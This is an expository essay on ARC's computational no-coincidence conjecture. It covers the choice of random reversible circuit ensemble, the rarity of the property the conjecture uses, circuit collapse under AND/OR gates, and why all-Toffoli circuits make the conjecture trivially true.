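# Choosing the random circuit ensemble in no-coincidence conjectures and heuristic explanations of neural networks

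## The no-coincidence conjecture and where randomness enters it

The computational no-coincidence conjecture is an open problem in theoretical computer science. It holds, roughly, that when a logic circuit has a property far too unlikely to have arisen by chance, there is a short explanation of that fact that a fast algorithm can check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on keeping AI systems in line with human intent, formulated the conjecture in 2023 and published it in February 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a post by Eric Neyman.

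We can say that a circuit has a property "by chance" only after choosing an ensemble, which is a collection of circuits with a probability attached to each. A single circuit is fixed, so it has a probability of having the property only if we treat it as a draw from such a collection. Depending on the ensemble, the conjecture can be empty, false, or much harder than anyone intended.

### Gowers's principle

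The idea behind the conjecture predates its formal version and comes from mathematical practice. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asked why mathematicians are so sure of some things that nobody has proved. One of his examples is the claim that π is a normal number, meaning that in the long run each digit takes up a tenth of its decimal places, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. Hardly any mathematician doubts this, although nobody knows how to prove it or even how to rule out that π contains only 0s and 1s from some point on.

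Gowers defends the belief in two steps. First, if π's digits had a bias, there would have to be a reason for it. This follows from what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason. Second, almost all the reasons he can imagine would produce a bias that shows within the first million digits, and the 62.8 trillion digits known when he wrote show none.

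A reason in this sense need not be a proof. ARC's example is Chebyshev's bias, the tendency of primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 to outnumber those that leave remainder 1. A good heuristic argument explains why this should happen, but the proof ARC has in mind assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Whether a coincidence is outrageous depends on the class of objects we compare it with, as an example from Gowers shows. He took five consecutive digits of $2^{1200}$, starting at the 201st, and added them to 1,000,000. Before checking, he put the chance that the result was prime at about 7%, because about 7% of the numbers in that range are prime. The result was 1,006,441, which is prime. This number is not random, and the 7% came from treating it as a typical member of a class. Had he used the last five digits of $2^{1200}$ instead, the 7% estimate would have been badly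 wrong, because every power of two ends in an even digit and the result could not have been prime.

The class also depends on what one knows. The number $e^{\pi\sqrt{163}}$ is within $10^{-12}$ of an integer. This is astonishing to someone who sees just another expression built from $e$, π and a square root, since the fractional parts of such numbers tend to spread evenly between 0 and 1. A number theorist who knows what is special about 163 puts the expression in a different class and is less surprised. Gowers ends by roughly defining a miracle as an outcome that has a very simple description and was very unlikely under the probability distribution one had in mind beforehand. Mathematicians can leave that distribution implicit when they reason informally, but they have to specify it to state a formal conjecture.

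### Reversible circuits

ARC chose circuits because it wanted a setting simple enough for exact statements and rich enough to contain coincidences of every kind. A bit is a 0 or a 1. A gate turns a few input bits into a few output bits, and a circuit joins gates with wires to turn an input string of bits into an output string. Many familiar gates lose information. For example, the AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs.

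A reversible gate always gives different outputs for different inputs. The standard example is the Toffoli gate, which takes three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third when the first two are both 1.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 001 | 001 |
| 010 | 010 |
| 011 | 011 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 101 | 101 |
| 110 | 111 |
| 111 | 110 |

Each of the eight three-bit strings appears exactly once in the right-hand column, so the gate is one-to-one. It only swaps the last two strings, and applying it again swaps them back.

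A circuit made only of reversible gates is itself reversible, because running the inverse gates in the opposite order undoes it, as *Two combinatorial MA-complete problems* (2020) explains in an appendix. A reversible circuit therefore permutes the bit strings of its length. Toffoli, NOT and CNOT gates (a CNOT flips one bit when another is 1) can still simulate any ordinary circuit, using some helper bits that start at 0 and a number of gates proportional to the original number. For instance, if the third wire of a Toffoli gate starts at 0, it ends as the AND of the other two.

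### The statement

A reversible circuit $C$ on $3n$ bits has property P if no input ending in $n$ zeros gives an output ending in $n$ zeros. Any of the $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros could be a counterexample. If $C$ were a uniformly random permutation, it would have property P with probability about $e^{-2^n}$, which is extremely small even for modest $n$.

Some circuits have the property all the same. Put a NOT gate on each of the $3n$ wires, and every input that ends in $n$ zeros comes out ending in $n$ ones. Here the reason is plain from a glance at the circuit. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason, if seldom such an obvious one, and that it always fits into a short string. In full, the conjecture asserts that there is an algorithm $V$, the verifier, which reads a circuit $C$ and an advice string π (the letter has nothing to do with the number), runs in time polynomial in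 the size of what it reads, and meets two demands:

- **Completeness.** For every reversible circuit $C$ that has property P, there is some advice string, of length polynomial in the size of $C$, that makes $V$ accept.
- **Soundness.** For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes $V$ accept.

"Polynomial" means that the time or length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. ARC suspects that the advice can be much shorter than this limit allows, roughly as long as the circuit's description.

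The advice string only has to exist. The conjecture doesn't require that anyone be able to find it or that it resemble an explanation. ARC concedes that some verifier might meet both of the conjecture's conditions on it while using the advice in a way that can't naturally be read as describing the circuit's structure. The formal conjecture would then be true without showing that the idea behind it is right.

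Acceptance by $V$ is also much weaker than a proof of P. Consider a circuit that leaves its first $n$ bits alone and scrambles the other $2n$ with no discernible pattern. Only $2^n$ essentially different inputs now matter, each with a chance of about $2^{-n}$ of being a witness, so P holds with probability roughly $1/e$, or 37%. Some of these circuits therefore have P just by luck. $V$ has to accept them, and since nothing visible distinguishes them from the similar circuits that lack P, ARC expects that "it leaves the first $n$ bits alone" will have to count as sufficient advice for all of them. So $V$ will accept many circuits that lack P. ARC describes it as a checker of heuristic arguments. The advice shows only that the circuit might well have P, given its structure.

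### How far the conjecture is from NP = coNP

The soundness demand stops at 99%, and the last 1% is what keeps the conjecture from being a statement that most complexity theorists disbelieve.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a fast algorithm can check. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, uses the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Finding such a group seems to require trying an impossible number of combinations, but anyone given the list of names can check it by going through the 44,850 pairs. In the class coNP, every "no" has such a certificate. Whether a circuit has property P is a coNP question, because a single input can certify a "no", and anyone can check it by running the circuit once. It is much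 less clear what could certify a "yes", short of running the circuit on all $2^{2n}$ inputs.

If NP and coNP were the same class, every yes-or-no question with short certificates for one answer would also have them for the other. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. A proof would also settle the P versus NP problem (this P is a class of problems, unrelated to property P). In December 2026, Computational Complexity ranked P versus NP as the biggest open problem in mathematics.

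ARC connects this to the conjecture by showing that deciding property P is as hard as any question in coNP. The argument starts from circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether an ordinary circuit $D$ with one output bit ever outputs 1. The claim that $D$ never outputs 1 is as hard as any in coNP, because every other coNP claim can be translated into a claim of this form.

Suppose $D$ reads $n$ bits. Build a reversible circuit $D'$ on three blocks of $n$ bits, $x$, $y$ and $z$, which works as follows. If $D(x) = 1$, it changes nothing. If $D(x) = 0$, it flips every bit of $z$. This is reversible, because $x$ survives and a second run undoes the first. Now look at the inputs that matter for P, those where $z$ is all zeros. When $D(x) = 1$ the output still ends in zeros, and the input is a witness. When $D(x) = 0$ the output ends in $n$ ones. So $D'$ has property P exactly when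 no $x$ makes $D$ output 1. (ARC's footnote has "satisfiable" at this point where it needs "unsatisfiable"; the construction is sound.)

Building $D'$ out of small gates takes helper bits that start at 0. Property P concerns only inputs whose last block is all zeros, so one can lengthen the blocks, use part of the last one for the helper bits, and restore it to zeros before the end.

This kind of hardness is common in problems about reversible circuits. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) states one such result in its title. *StoqMA meets distribution testing* (2020) likewise finds that checking whether two reversible circuits always agree is coNP-complete, meaning that it is in coNP and as hard as any problem there. As with P, a single input on which the circuits differ shows that they don't always agree, but no short certificate is known for showing that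 they do.

Changing 99% to 100% makes the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP. The 100% version has to require that $V$ accept no advice for any circuit that lacks P, because requiring $V$ to reject every random circuit would contradict the requirement that it accept the few that have P. (This distinction makes no real difference to the 99% version. Jacob Hilton of ARC pointed out that "99% of random circuits" and "99% of random circuits without P" amount to the same thing if only a vanishing share of random circuits have P.) The advice strings that $V$ accepts are then certificates for P. Because P is as hard as anything in coNP, every coNP question would have certificates for "yes", and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, then P has certificates, and $V$ can check them.

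The 100% version depends only on which circuits the ensemble can produce, not on how likely each one is. In the 99% version, $V$ may be wrong about a set of circuits as long as that set is rare under the ensemble. For example, a verifier could begin by accepting, without further checks, any circuit whose mix of gates is wildly different from that of a typical draw. It would wrongly accept many circuits and still be sound.

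### What ARC wants from it

ARC came to this question from studying neural networks rather than from complexity theory. A trained network scores far better on its training data than a network with random weights would. ARC considers this surprising in the same sense as P, and thinks something in the weights must explain it. ARC wants to find what that is and use it, for instance to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic, or to notice when a model's output looks good for an unusual reason.

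People don't need to understand the explanation for these purposes. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, November 2025) describes explanations written in a formal language for an algorithm to read, which may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. The post gives a toy example of how such an explanation could reduce the number of runs needed to estimate a small probability. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and the explanation shows that the three are independent. The probability of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating this probability by running the model on random inputs would take about $10^{18}$ runs, whereas estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total. The advice string in the conjecture is a simplified version of this kind of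 explanation, and the verifier is a simplified version of the algorithm that reads it.

The idea has outlasted several changes to ARC's research programme. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026) counts it among the oldest parts of the agenda and again illustrates it with a random reversible circuit, this time one that happens to return every input unchanged. It also says that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's returning executive director splits the programme into two bets. The first, which the director considers very likely to hold, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second, which the director gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanations for a trained network is not much harder than training it. The no-coincidence conjecture bears only on the first bet, because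 it does not address how to find explanations.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) take the conjecture's truth as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure, and its falsity as evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect some inside AI models. The inference from falsity seems too strong. Completeness covers every circuit, so a few exceptions at each size could be enough to make the conjecture false, even if training never produced anything like them. ARC's reaction to a refutation would be milder but still serious, since it might lose faith in the idea that networks are explainable and change direction.

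ARC thinks that the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could strictly rule out that some circuit has P by luck. The realistic hope is to find a specific verifier that people have good reason to trust, rather than to prove the conjecture.

### Where the ensemble enters

The ensemble does two jobs in all this, and only one of them is visible in the formal statement.

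Randomness enters the conjecture explicitly in the soundness requirement, where the ensemble determines which circuits $V$ must reject. It also enters through the motivation, because P counts as an outrageous coincidence, and so calls for a reason, only if circuits from the ensemble almost never have it. Hilton says that if a substantial share of random circuits had P, calling it outrageous would no longer make sense. If more than 1% of them had P, no verifier could exist, because completeness would require $V$ to accept more circuits than soundness allows.

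Completeness, by contrast, does not depend on the ensemble. It covers every reversible circuit with property P, including any that an adversary has built to hide its structure. Changing the ensemble changes only how freely $V$ may accept, but that can make the verifier's task trivial. If every circuit in the ensemble had a witness that one could write down in advance, $V$ could test that one input, ignore the advice, and satisfy both demands without explaining anything. ARC seems aware of this danger, since it considers its conjecture more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons.

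ARC specifies its proposed ensemble only in a footnote. A random circuit has $n^2$ layers. In each layer, the $3n$ wires are randomly divided among $n$ gates, three to a gate. Each gate is chosen uniformly at random from the $8! = 40{,}320$ permutations of the eight three-bit strings, which include the Toffoli gate. With $n = 10$, the circuit has 30 wires and 100 layers of 10 gates, or 1,000 gates, and about a million inputs could be counterexamples to P.

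ARC offers these details "to be concrete" and thinks the distribution probably does not matter too much for the formal statement, as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix well. A circuit mixes well when its outputs on different inputs look like those of a uniformly random permutation. The estimate of $e^{-2^n}$ depends on this resemblance, which ARC justifies with a further conjecture that random reversible circuits of depth only slightly more than proportional to $n$ are already pseudorandom. This means that no efficient algorithm that can only query the circuits can distinguish them from uniformly random permutations. If the conjecture holds, $n^2$ layers are more than enough. But depth does not guarantee mixing for every choice of gates. For example, a circuit made only of Toffoli gates maps the all-zeros string to itself, however many layers it has.

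## Choosing a property that chance would almost never produce

Suppose for the moment that random reversible circuits mix perfectly. The estimate of $e^{-2^n}$ for the chance of property P then comes from a short count. Each of the $2^{2n}$ inputs that end in $n$ zeros is a witness with chance $2^{-n}$, because that is how often a random output ends in $n$ zeros. On average a circuit therefore has $2^{2n} \cdot 2^{-n} = 2^n$ witnesses, and it has P only if it has none:

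$$\left(1-2^{-n}\right)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

With $n = 5$ there are 15 wires and 1,024 inputs to consider, each with a 1 in 32 chance of being a witness. We expect 32 witnesses, and the chance of finding none is about $e^{-32}$, or $10^{-14}$. With $n = 10$ we expect 1,024 witnesses, and the chance of none is about $10^{-445}$. (The formula treats the outputs as independent, which is slightly wrong because a permutation never repeats an output. The exact figure is smaller than $e^{-2^n}$ by a factor of about 2.7, and nothing below depends on it.)

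### Too rare for any circuit to have it by luck

Hilton wanted a property with a chance even smaller than $10^{-14}$ because we have to compare the chance with the number of circuits we could have picked. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, we should expect about ten to be true by luck, and we shouldn't look for a reason behind those ten. Completeness covers every circuit with P, so ARC needed a property so unlikely that we would expect no circuit to have it by luck.

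We can check whether P is rare enough in the ensemble from ARC's footnote. There are $(3n)!/(6^n\,n!)$ ways to divide $3n$ wires into groups of three, and $40{,}320^n$ ways to choose a gate for each group. Each of a circuit's $n^2$ layers has its own grouping and gates. Multiplying the total number of circuits by $e^{-2^n}$ gives the number we would expect to have P by chance.

| $n$ | Wires | Chance of P | Number of circuits | Expected number with P by luck |
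|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | $10^{-14}$ | $10^{729}$ | $10^{715}$ |
| 10 | 30 | $10^{-445}$ | $10^{6{,}414}$ | $10^{5{,}969}$ |
| 15 | 45 | $10^{-14{,}231}$ | $10^{22{,}809}$ | $10^{8{,}578}$ |
| 16 | 48 | $10^{-28{,}462}$ | $10^{27{,}907}$ | $10^{-555}$ |
| 20 | 60 | $10^{-455{,}391}$ | $10^{56{,}033}$ | $10^{-399{,}358}$ |

P fails Hilton's test for small circuits and passes it from $n = 16$ on. After that the gap widens quickly, because $2^n$ doubles each time $n$ increases by 1, while the exponent in the number of circuits grows only a little faster than $n^3$. The small cases don't affect the conjecture, because $V$ can try every input for the finitely many values of $n$ below 16.

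Completeness also covers circuits much deeper than $n^2$ layers, and with enough gates there are again enough circuits for some to have P by luck. But this takes roughly $2^n$ gates, up to a logarithmic factor. Since $V$ may run in time polynomial in the size of the circuit, it then has enough time to check P without an explanation, by running the circuit on all $2^{2n}$ inputs.

The figure $e^{-2^n}$ estimates the chance of P from luck alone, and ARC points out that the real chance is much higher. The circuit that negates every bit has P, and so do others like it. At $n = 20$, any single circuit has a probability of $10^{-56{,}033}$ under ARC's ensemble, far above the $10^{-455{,}391}$ expected from luck. Any proved upper bound on the chance of P in real circuits must therefore be far weaker than $e^{-2^n}$. The conjecture needs this gap between the real chance and luck, because it means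 that nearly all circuits with P should have it for a reason. ARC looked at small reversible circuits and reports that the ones with P had a very obvious structure that gave it to them, but concedes that larger circuits might be different.

### Counting triangles

ARC applied the same test to a simpler problem before it turned to circuits. In that problem, a random graph has three groups of $n$ points, and each of the $3n^2$ possible edges between points of different groups appears with a probability $p$ of order $n^{-0.5}$. A triangle is three points, one from each group, with all three edges between them. Each of the $n^3$ possible triangles appears with a probability of order $n^{-1.5}$, so the average number of triangles is of order $n^{1.5}$. The variance is of the same order, so the standard deviation is of order $n^{0.75}$.

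ARC counted $n^{1.75+\varepsilon}$ triangles as an outrageous coincidence, for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. The exponent 1.75 comes from an estimate that treats the number of triangles as normally distributed. A count that high is about $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ standard deviations above the average, so its probability would be roughly $e^{-n^{2+2\varepsilon}/2}$. For large $n$, that is far smaller than $1/2^{3n^2}$, where $2^{3n^2}$ is the number of possible graphs.

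The corresponding no-coincidence statement is that some linear-time verifier accepts every graph with that many triangles, given suitable advice, and rejects almost every random graph, whatever the advice. The time limit is linear because a polynomial-time verifier could just count the triangles. This version is true. Hilton leaves the proof as an exercise, with the hint that the number of triangles is the trace of a product of matrices, which leads to a short argument.

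Let $A$ be the $n \times n$ table with a 1 for each edge between the first and second groups and a 0 elsewhere, and let $B$ and $C$ be the tables for the other two pairs of groups. The number of triangles is then $\mathrm{tr}(ABC)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. Subtract $p$ from every entry to get $A'$, $B'$ and $C'$, which record only departures from the average density. A standard inequality says that

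$$|\mathrm{tr}(A'B'C')| \le \|A'\| \cdot \|B'\|_F \cdot \|C'\|_F.$$

$\|A'\|$ is the largest factor by which $A'$ can stretch a vector, and $\|B'\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $B'$. In a random graph, $\|A'\|$ is of order $n^{0.25}$ and the other two factors are each of order $n^{0.75}$, so the product is of order $n^{1.75}$. The terms involving $p$ add less than this. A graph with $n^{1.75+\varepsilon}$ triangles must therefore have far too many edges, which $V$ detects by counting them, or one of the three tables must stretch some vector far too much.

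In the second case, the advice is a list of weights for the points of two groups, chosen so that heavily weighted points share more edges than density $p$ predicts. $V$ goes through the edges once, adds up the product of the endpoints' weights for each edge, and subtracts the total expected at density $p$. It accepts if the result is larger than almost any random graph could produce with any list of weights.

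So every outrageous surplus of triangles has the same kind of explanation, which one fixed test can find. ARC considered this true, but for an uninteresting reason. Two researchers extended the result from triangles to polygons with any fixed number of sides, and then to permanents. (The permanent of a table of 0s and 1s is the number of ways to pick a 1 from each row without using any column twice.) Nobody knows a fast way to compute permanents, but they also turned out to be too limited a setting, so a quantity that is hard to compute won't necessarily have interesting coincidences.

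### A circuit that always outputs 1

Circuits are a richer setting, because many mathematical claims can be restated as claims about circuits. ARC's example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Take a circuit that reads five numbers $k$, $p$, $q$, $a$ and $b$, and outputs 1 if $p + q = 2k$ and neither $p$ nor $q$ equals $ab$. For numbers up to any given size, Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that for every $k > 1$ there are $p$ and $q$ that make the circuit output 1 for all $a, b > 1$.

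ARC first tried ordinary circuits with $n$ input bits and one output bit, using the property that the circuit outputs 1 on every input. A uniformly random function has this property with probability $2^{-2^n}$, so on a naive count it is about as improbable as P. ARC abandoned this version for two reasons.

A verifier can succeed by sampling. Suppose $V$ runs the circuit on seven fixed inputs and accepts if it outputs 1 each time. Every circuit with the property passes, and a random function passes with chance 1 in 128, which is below the permitted 1%. $V$ therefore meets both requirements without using the advice, and it would also accept a circuit that outputs 1 on those seven inputs and 0 on all the others. Sampling works because a random function violates the property on about half of all inputs, so even though the property is extremely rare, a few samples usually reveal a violation.

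The other reason is that the figure $2^{-2^n}$ comes from treating random circuits as random functions, and ordinary random circuits often don't behave like them.

### What deep random circuits compute

Brodsky and Pippenger, in *The Boolean Functions Computed by Random Boolean Formulas*, study a process that builds circuits in rounds. It starts from a pool that can contain the $n$ input bits, their negations and the constants 0 and 1. In each round, the process makes new formulas by feeding random formulas from the previous round into a fixed gate. After $i$ rounds, each formula is a tree of gates $i$ levels deep.

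The AND gate is easy to work out by hand. Start with the full pool and fix any input. Exactly half of the pool is 1 on that input, since each bit sits next to its negation and 0 sits next to 1. A random formula from the pool therefore outputs 1 with probability $p = 1/2$. An AND of two formulas outputs 1 only if both do, so each round replaces $p$ by $p^2$:

$$\tfrac12,\quad \tfrac14,\quad \tfrac1{16},\quad \tfrac1{256},\quad \tfrac1{65{,}536},\quad 2^{-32},\ \dots$$

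With $n = 20$ there are $2^{20}$ inputs. After five rounds, the chance that the formula outputs 1 on any of them is at most $2^{20} \cdot 2^{-32}$, or 1 in 4,096, so almost every formula is already the constant 0. OR gates lead to the constant 1 in the same way.

Choosing between AND and OR by a coin flip at each gate looks like a remedy, and it does keep $p$ at 1/2. But consider two inputs, and let $d$ be the chance that a random formula gives different outputs on them. Both outputs are 1 with chance $(1-d)/2$. After an AND, both are 1 with chance $(1-d)^2/4$ and each on its own is 1 with chance 1/4, so they differ with chance

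$$2\left(\tfrac14 - \tfrac{(1-d)^2}{4}\right) = d - \tfrac{d^2}{2}.$$

An OR gives the same result by symmetry. Two inputs that differ in half their bits start at about $d = 1/2$. After 100 rounds $d is below 2%, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. In the limit, half the formulas are the constant 0 and half are the constant 1, so a circuit that always outputs 1 is unsurprising. This matches ARC's complaint that sufficiently deep layered circuits are mostly constant. The conjecture would be false for this ensemble, because half of all random circuits would always output 1 and soundness allows only 1%.

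XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, avoids the collapse, but combining XORs gives only linear functions, meaning the XOR of some of the input bits, possibly negated. There are $2^{n+1}$ of these, and Brodsky and Pippenger show that with the full pool the process converges to the uniform distribution over them. The chance of always outputting 1 is then $2^{-(n+1)}$, or 1 in 64 for $n = 5$, and $n+1$ test inputs are enough to determine with certainty whether a circuit does so.

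A gate works if it is nonlinear and balanced, meaning that it outputs 1 on exactly half of its possible inputs. Petr Savický proved in 1990 that any such gate, started from the full pool, leads to the uniform distribution over all functions of $n$ bits. The majority gate, which outputs the value that most of its three inputs have, is an example.

The outcome also depends on the pool. Suppose the pool contains only the $n$ input bits, and the gate computes (a OR b) AND (c OR d). One round then turns $p$ into $(2p - p^2)^2$, which leaves $p$ unchanged at about 0.382, moves larger values towards 1 and moves smaller values towards 0. Every deep formula ends up computing the same function, which outputs 1 when more than 38.2% of the input bits are 1. Brodsky and Pippenger prove that, without negations in the pool, unbalanced gates whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input rises from 0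 to 1 always lead to a single threshold function, usually after a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$.

These formulas are trees, whereas a circuit can use the output of a gate more than once. Mozeika, Li and Saad (2020), in *Space of Functions Computed by Deep-Layered Machines*, analyse layered circuits in which each gate takes its inputs from a few randomly chosen gates in the layer below. They follow all $2^n$ inputs through the circuit at once, and find that for infinitely wide layers the distribution of functions changes from layer to layer by the same rule as in the trees. It again converges to a single function with AND and OR gates, and to the uniform distribution with majority gates and the full pool. As the circuit gets deeper, the entropy of the distribution (a measure of how many different functions it is spread over) rises briefly and then falls steadily to zero with AND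 gates, while with majority gates it climbs to the maximum of $2^n$ bits. Mozeika, Saad and Raymond (2010), in *Noisy Random Boolean Formulae*, had already noted that familiar gates tend to give trivial functions when applied at random, and used a variant of Savický's process to get typical ones. Dunbar and Aaronson arrive at a similar pair of conditions for wide neural networks, where the function applied by each unit has to be nonlinear and average to zero.

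A suitable gate could therefore have partly fixed the ensemble, and ARC allows that a clever choice of distribution might do so. But these circuits look better with infinitely wide layers than they are with finite ones. If two inputs produce the same bits throughout one layer, they produce the same bits in every later layer. With balanced gates, such mergers are rare, with a probability of something like $2^{-N}$ per layer for two unrelated-looking inputs in a layer of $N$ gates, but they accumulate with depth.

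### Never all zeros

ARC's second attempt used circuits with $2n$ input bits and $n$ output bits, and the property that the output is never all zeros. A random function maps each of the $2^{2n}$ inputs to all zeros with chance $2^{-n}$, so it has the property with chance $e^{-2^n}$, the same as for P.

This property keeps a verifier from succeeding by sampling inputs. A typical circuit has many counterexamples, but they are so sparse that finding one at $n = 50$ would take about $10^{15}$ tries. A verifier that tries polynomially many inputs will find no counterexample for almost any circuit, so it can't distinguish the circuits that have the property from those that don't.

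The circuits still collapse, and the damage to the conjecture depends on the gates. A collapsed circuit outputs the same string for every input. If AND gates have made that string all zeros, $V$ only has to test one input, and the conjecture is true but trivial. With the coin-flip mixture of AND and OR, the string is roughly random, so it is almost never all zeros. Nearly every circuit then has the property, and the conjecture is false again.

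Reversible gates prevent the collapse because two different inputs stay different through every layer. But a reversible circuit produces every possible output string exactly once, so some input always produces the all-zeros string. The property therefore has to change, and P restricts the inputs as well as the outputs.

Letting the lengths vary shows why the circuit has $3n$ bits. Take a reversible circuit on $m$ bits, and call an input a witness if it ends in $a$ zeros and its output ends in $b$ zeros. We expect $2^{m-a-b}$ witnesses, and this number has to be large for their absence to be outrageous. A random input that ends in $a$ zeros is a witness with chance $2^{-b}$, so $b$ has to be large to keep $V$ from easily finding a witness by sampling. $V$ can also run the circuit backwards from a random output that ends in $b$ zeros. The resulting input ends in $a$ zeros with chance $2^{-a}$,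 so $a$ has to be large too. Setting $m = 3n$ and $a = b = n$ meets all three requirements.

As far as ARC knows, the reversible version avoids the faults of the other two. A cleverer way of choosing test inputs might still make P trivial to verify, in which case ARC would want to revise the statement again.

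## Choosing the gates and checking what they leave unchanged

In a comment on the post in which ARC published its conjecture, the LessWrong user evalu pointed out that a circuit made only of Toffoli gates sends all zeros to all zeros, unless it has helper bits set to 1. An ensemble of such circuits without those helper bits would therefore make the conjecture trivially true. A reader could easily assume this ensemble, because the Toffoli gate is ARC's own example of a reversible gate.

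### Strings that no Toffoli gate can change

A Toffoli gate flips one wire when two others, its controls, both carry a 1. A string with at most one 1 can't satisfy both controls, so every circuit of Toffoli gates leaves it unchanged. *Synthesis of Reversible Logic Circuits* proves that on four or more wires, circuits of Toffoli gates can produce exactly the even permutations that leave all these strings unchanged. A permutation is even if it can be produced by an even number of swaps of two strings.

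On $3n$ wires there are $3n+1$ such strings, namely the all-zeros string and the $3n$ strings with a single 1. The all-zeros string ends in $n$ zeros, and so do the $2n$ strings whose 1 is among the first $2n$ bits. Every Toffoli circuit leaves these strings unchanged, so it has at least $2n+1$ witnesses, and the probability of P in this ensemble is exactly zero. For $n = 10$, we can write down 21 witnesses without looking at the circuit.

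Let $V$ run the circuit on the all-zeros input, ignore the advice string, and accept exactly when the output does not end in $n$ zeros.

Completeness holds for every reversible circuit, including those with other gates. The all-zeros input ends in $n$ zeros, so if a circuit has P, its output on that input does not, and $V$ accepts. Soundness also holds, because every circuit in the ensemble returns all zeros on that input, so $V$ rejects all of them whatever the advice, which is more than soundness requires. The conjecture is therefore true for Toffoli circuits, but this proof doesn't explain why any circuit has P. Restricting completeness to Toffoli circuits wouldn't help, because none of them has P and $V$ could reject everything.

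Helper bits fixed at 1 would change this, because a Toffoli gate acts as a CNOT when one control is held at 1 and as a NOT when both are. But in the conjecture all $3n$ wires carry input, so none is guaranteed to be 1.

### When witnesses are easy to find

The argument also works if the witness varies from circuit to circuit. Suppose an efficient algorithm takes a circuit as input and finds a witness for 99% of the ensemble. Without any advice, $V$ can run that algorithm, check the string it returns, and reject the circuit if the string is a witness. A circuit with P has no witnesses, so $V$ never rejects one, and it rejects 99% of random circuits.

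If the algorithm is randomized, $V$ needs a source of random bits. They can't come from the advice string, because soundness has to hold for every advice string, including the one containing the bits on which the algorithm does worst. $V$ can instead use a pseudorandom generator with a fixed seed, as long as the algorithm works as well with its output as with truly random bits.

So the conjecture is interesting only for ensembles in which witnesses are plentiful but hard to find. A gate set can express hard problems without producing such an ensemble. *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* proves its title result for any gate set that includes the Toffoli gate. Some pairs of Toffoli circuits are therefore very hard to compare, yet the all-zeros string is a witness for every Toffoli circuit. Both can be true because comparing two circuits is a different problem from finding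 a witness.

Keeping the Toffoli gates and amending P so that strings with at most one 1 no longer count fails at moderate sizes, because strings with two 1s are slow to change. Suppose each layer assigns the $3n$ wires at random to $n$ Toffoli gates, as in ARC's ensemble. Two given wires land in the same gate with probability $2/(3n-1)$, and they are its two controls in a third of those cases. With $n = 10$, a string with two 1s therefore has only a 2.3% chance of changing in any given layer, and about a 10% chance of staying unchanged through all 100 layers. There are 190 such strings that end in ten zeros, so on average about 19 of them are still witnesses, and $V$ can test all 190. The average falls as the circuits grow, to about 0.07 at $n = 50$, but changing the gates is still a cleaner remedy than amending P.

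### The gates in the mixing theorems

The comment also raised a puzzle about *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* (Gay, He and colleagues, 2025), which ARC cites for earlier work on random reversible circuits. The paper's main theorem implies that a sufficiently deep random circuit sends any given input to an almost uniformly random string. That can't be true of circuits that always leave the all-zeros input unchanged, so evalu reasoned that the paper must avoid the problem somehow.

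It does so through its gates. Gay and colleagues allow arbitrary three-bit gates, and add that the result still holds if every gate is of a type they call DES[2], after the Data Encryption Standard. Such a gate leaves two bits $x_1, x_2$ alone and adds some function of them to a third:

$$(x_1, x_2, b) \mapsto (x_1, x_2, b \oplus f(x_1, x_2)),$$

where $\oplus$ is XOR. There are 16 possible functions $f$. If $f$ is the AND of the two bits, the gate is a Toffoli gate. If $f$ just copies one of them, it is a CNOT. If $f$ is always 1, it is a plain NOT gate, and a NOT gate changes every string, so no string can be fixed by all the gates. On 000, a DES[2] gate with a random $f$ flips the third bit half the time, because $f(0,0) = 1$ for eight of the 16 functions.

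The terminology probably caused the confusion. A footnote in *Pseudorandom Permutations from Random Reversible Circuits* (He and O'Donnell, 2024) lists "Toffoli" among the many names for any gate in this family, while most other authors apply it only to the gate that uses AND.

Gay and colleagues also show that the exact choice of gate set matters little if the set can produce every permutation of the eight three-bit strings on three wires. Using such a set in place of arbitrary gates slows mixing by at most a constant factor. The constant in their proof is $(8!)^3$, about 66 trillion, which is presumably far larger than necessary. Toffoli gates don't meet this condition. Shende and colleagues point out that on three wires they can only rearrange 011, 101, 110 and 111, so they produce only 24 of the 40,320 permutations.

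Adding NOT gates is enough to repair the set. Four gates make a CNOT: a Toffoli gate, a NOT on one of its controls, then the same two gates again. Together they flip the target exactly when the other control is 1. Shende and colleagues prove that NOT, CNOT and Toffoli gates produce every even permutation without any helper bits. Adding only CNOT gates would not have been enough, because a CNOT also leaves the all-zeros input unchanged.

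The NOT gates also have to appear often enough. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 gates, each of which is a NOT with probability 1 in 100,000 and otherwise a Toffoli gate. About 99% of these circuits contain no NOT, so the all-zeros test works on them, even though the gate set can produce every even permutation.

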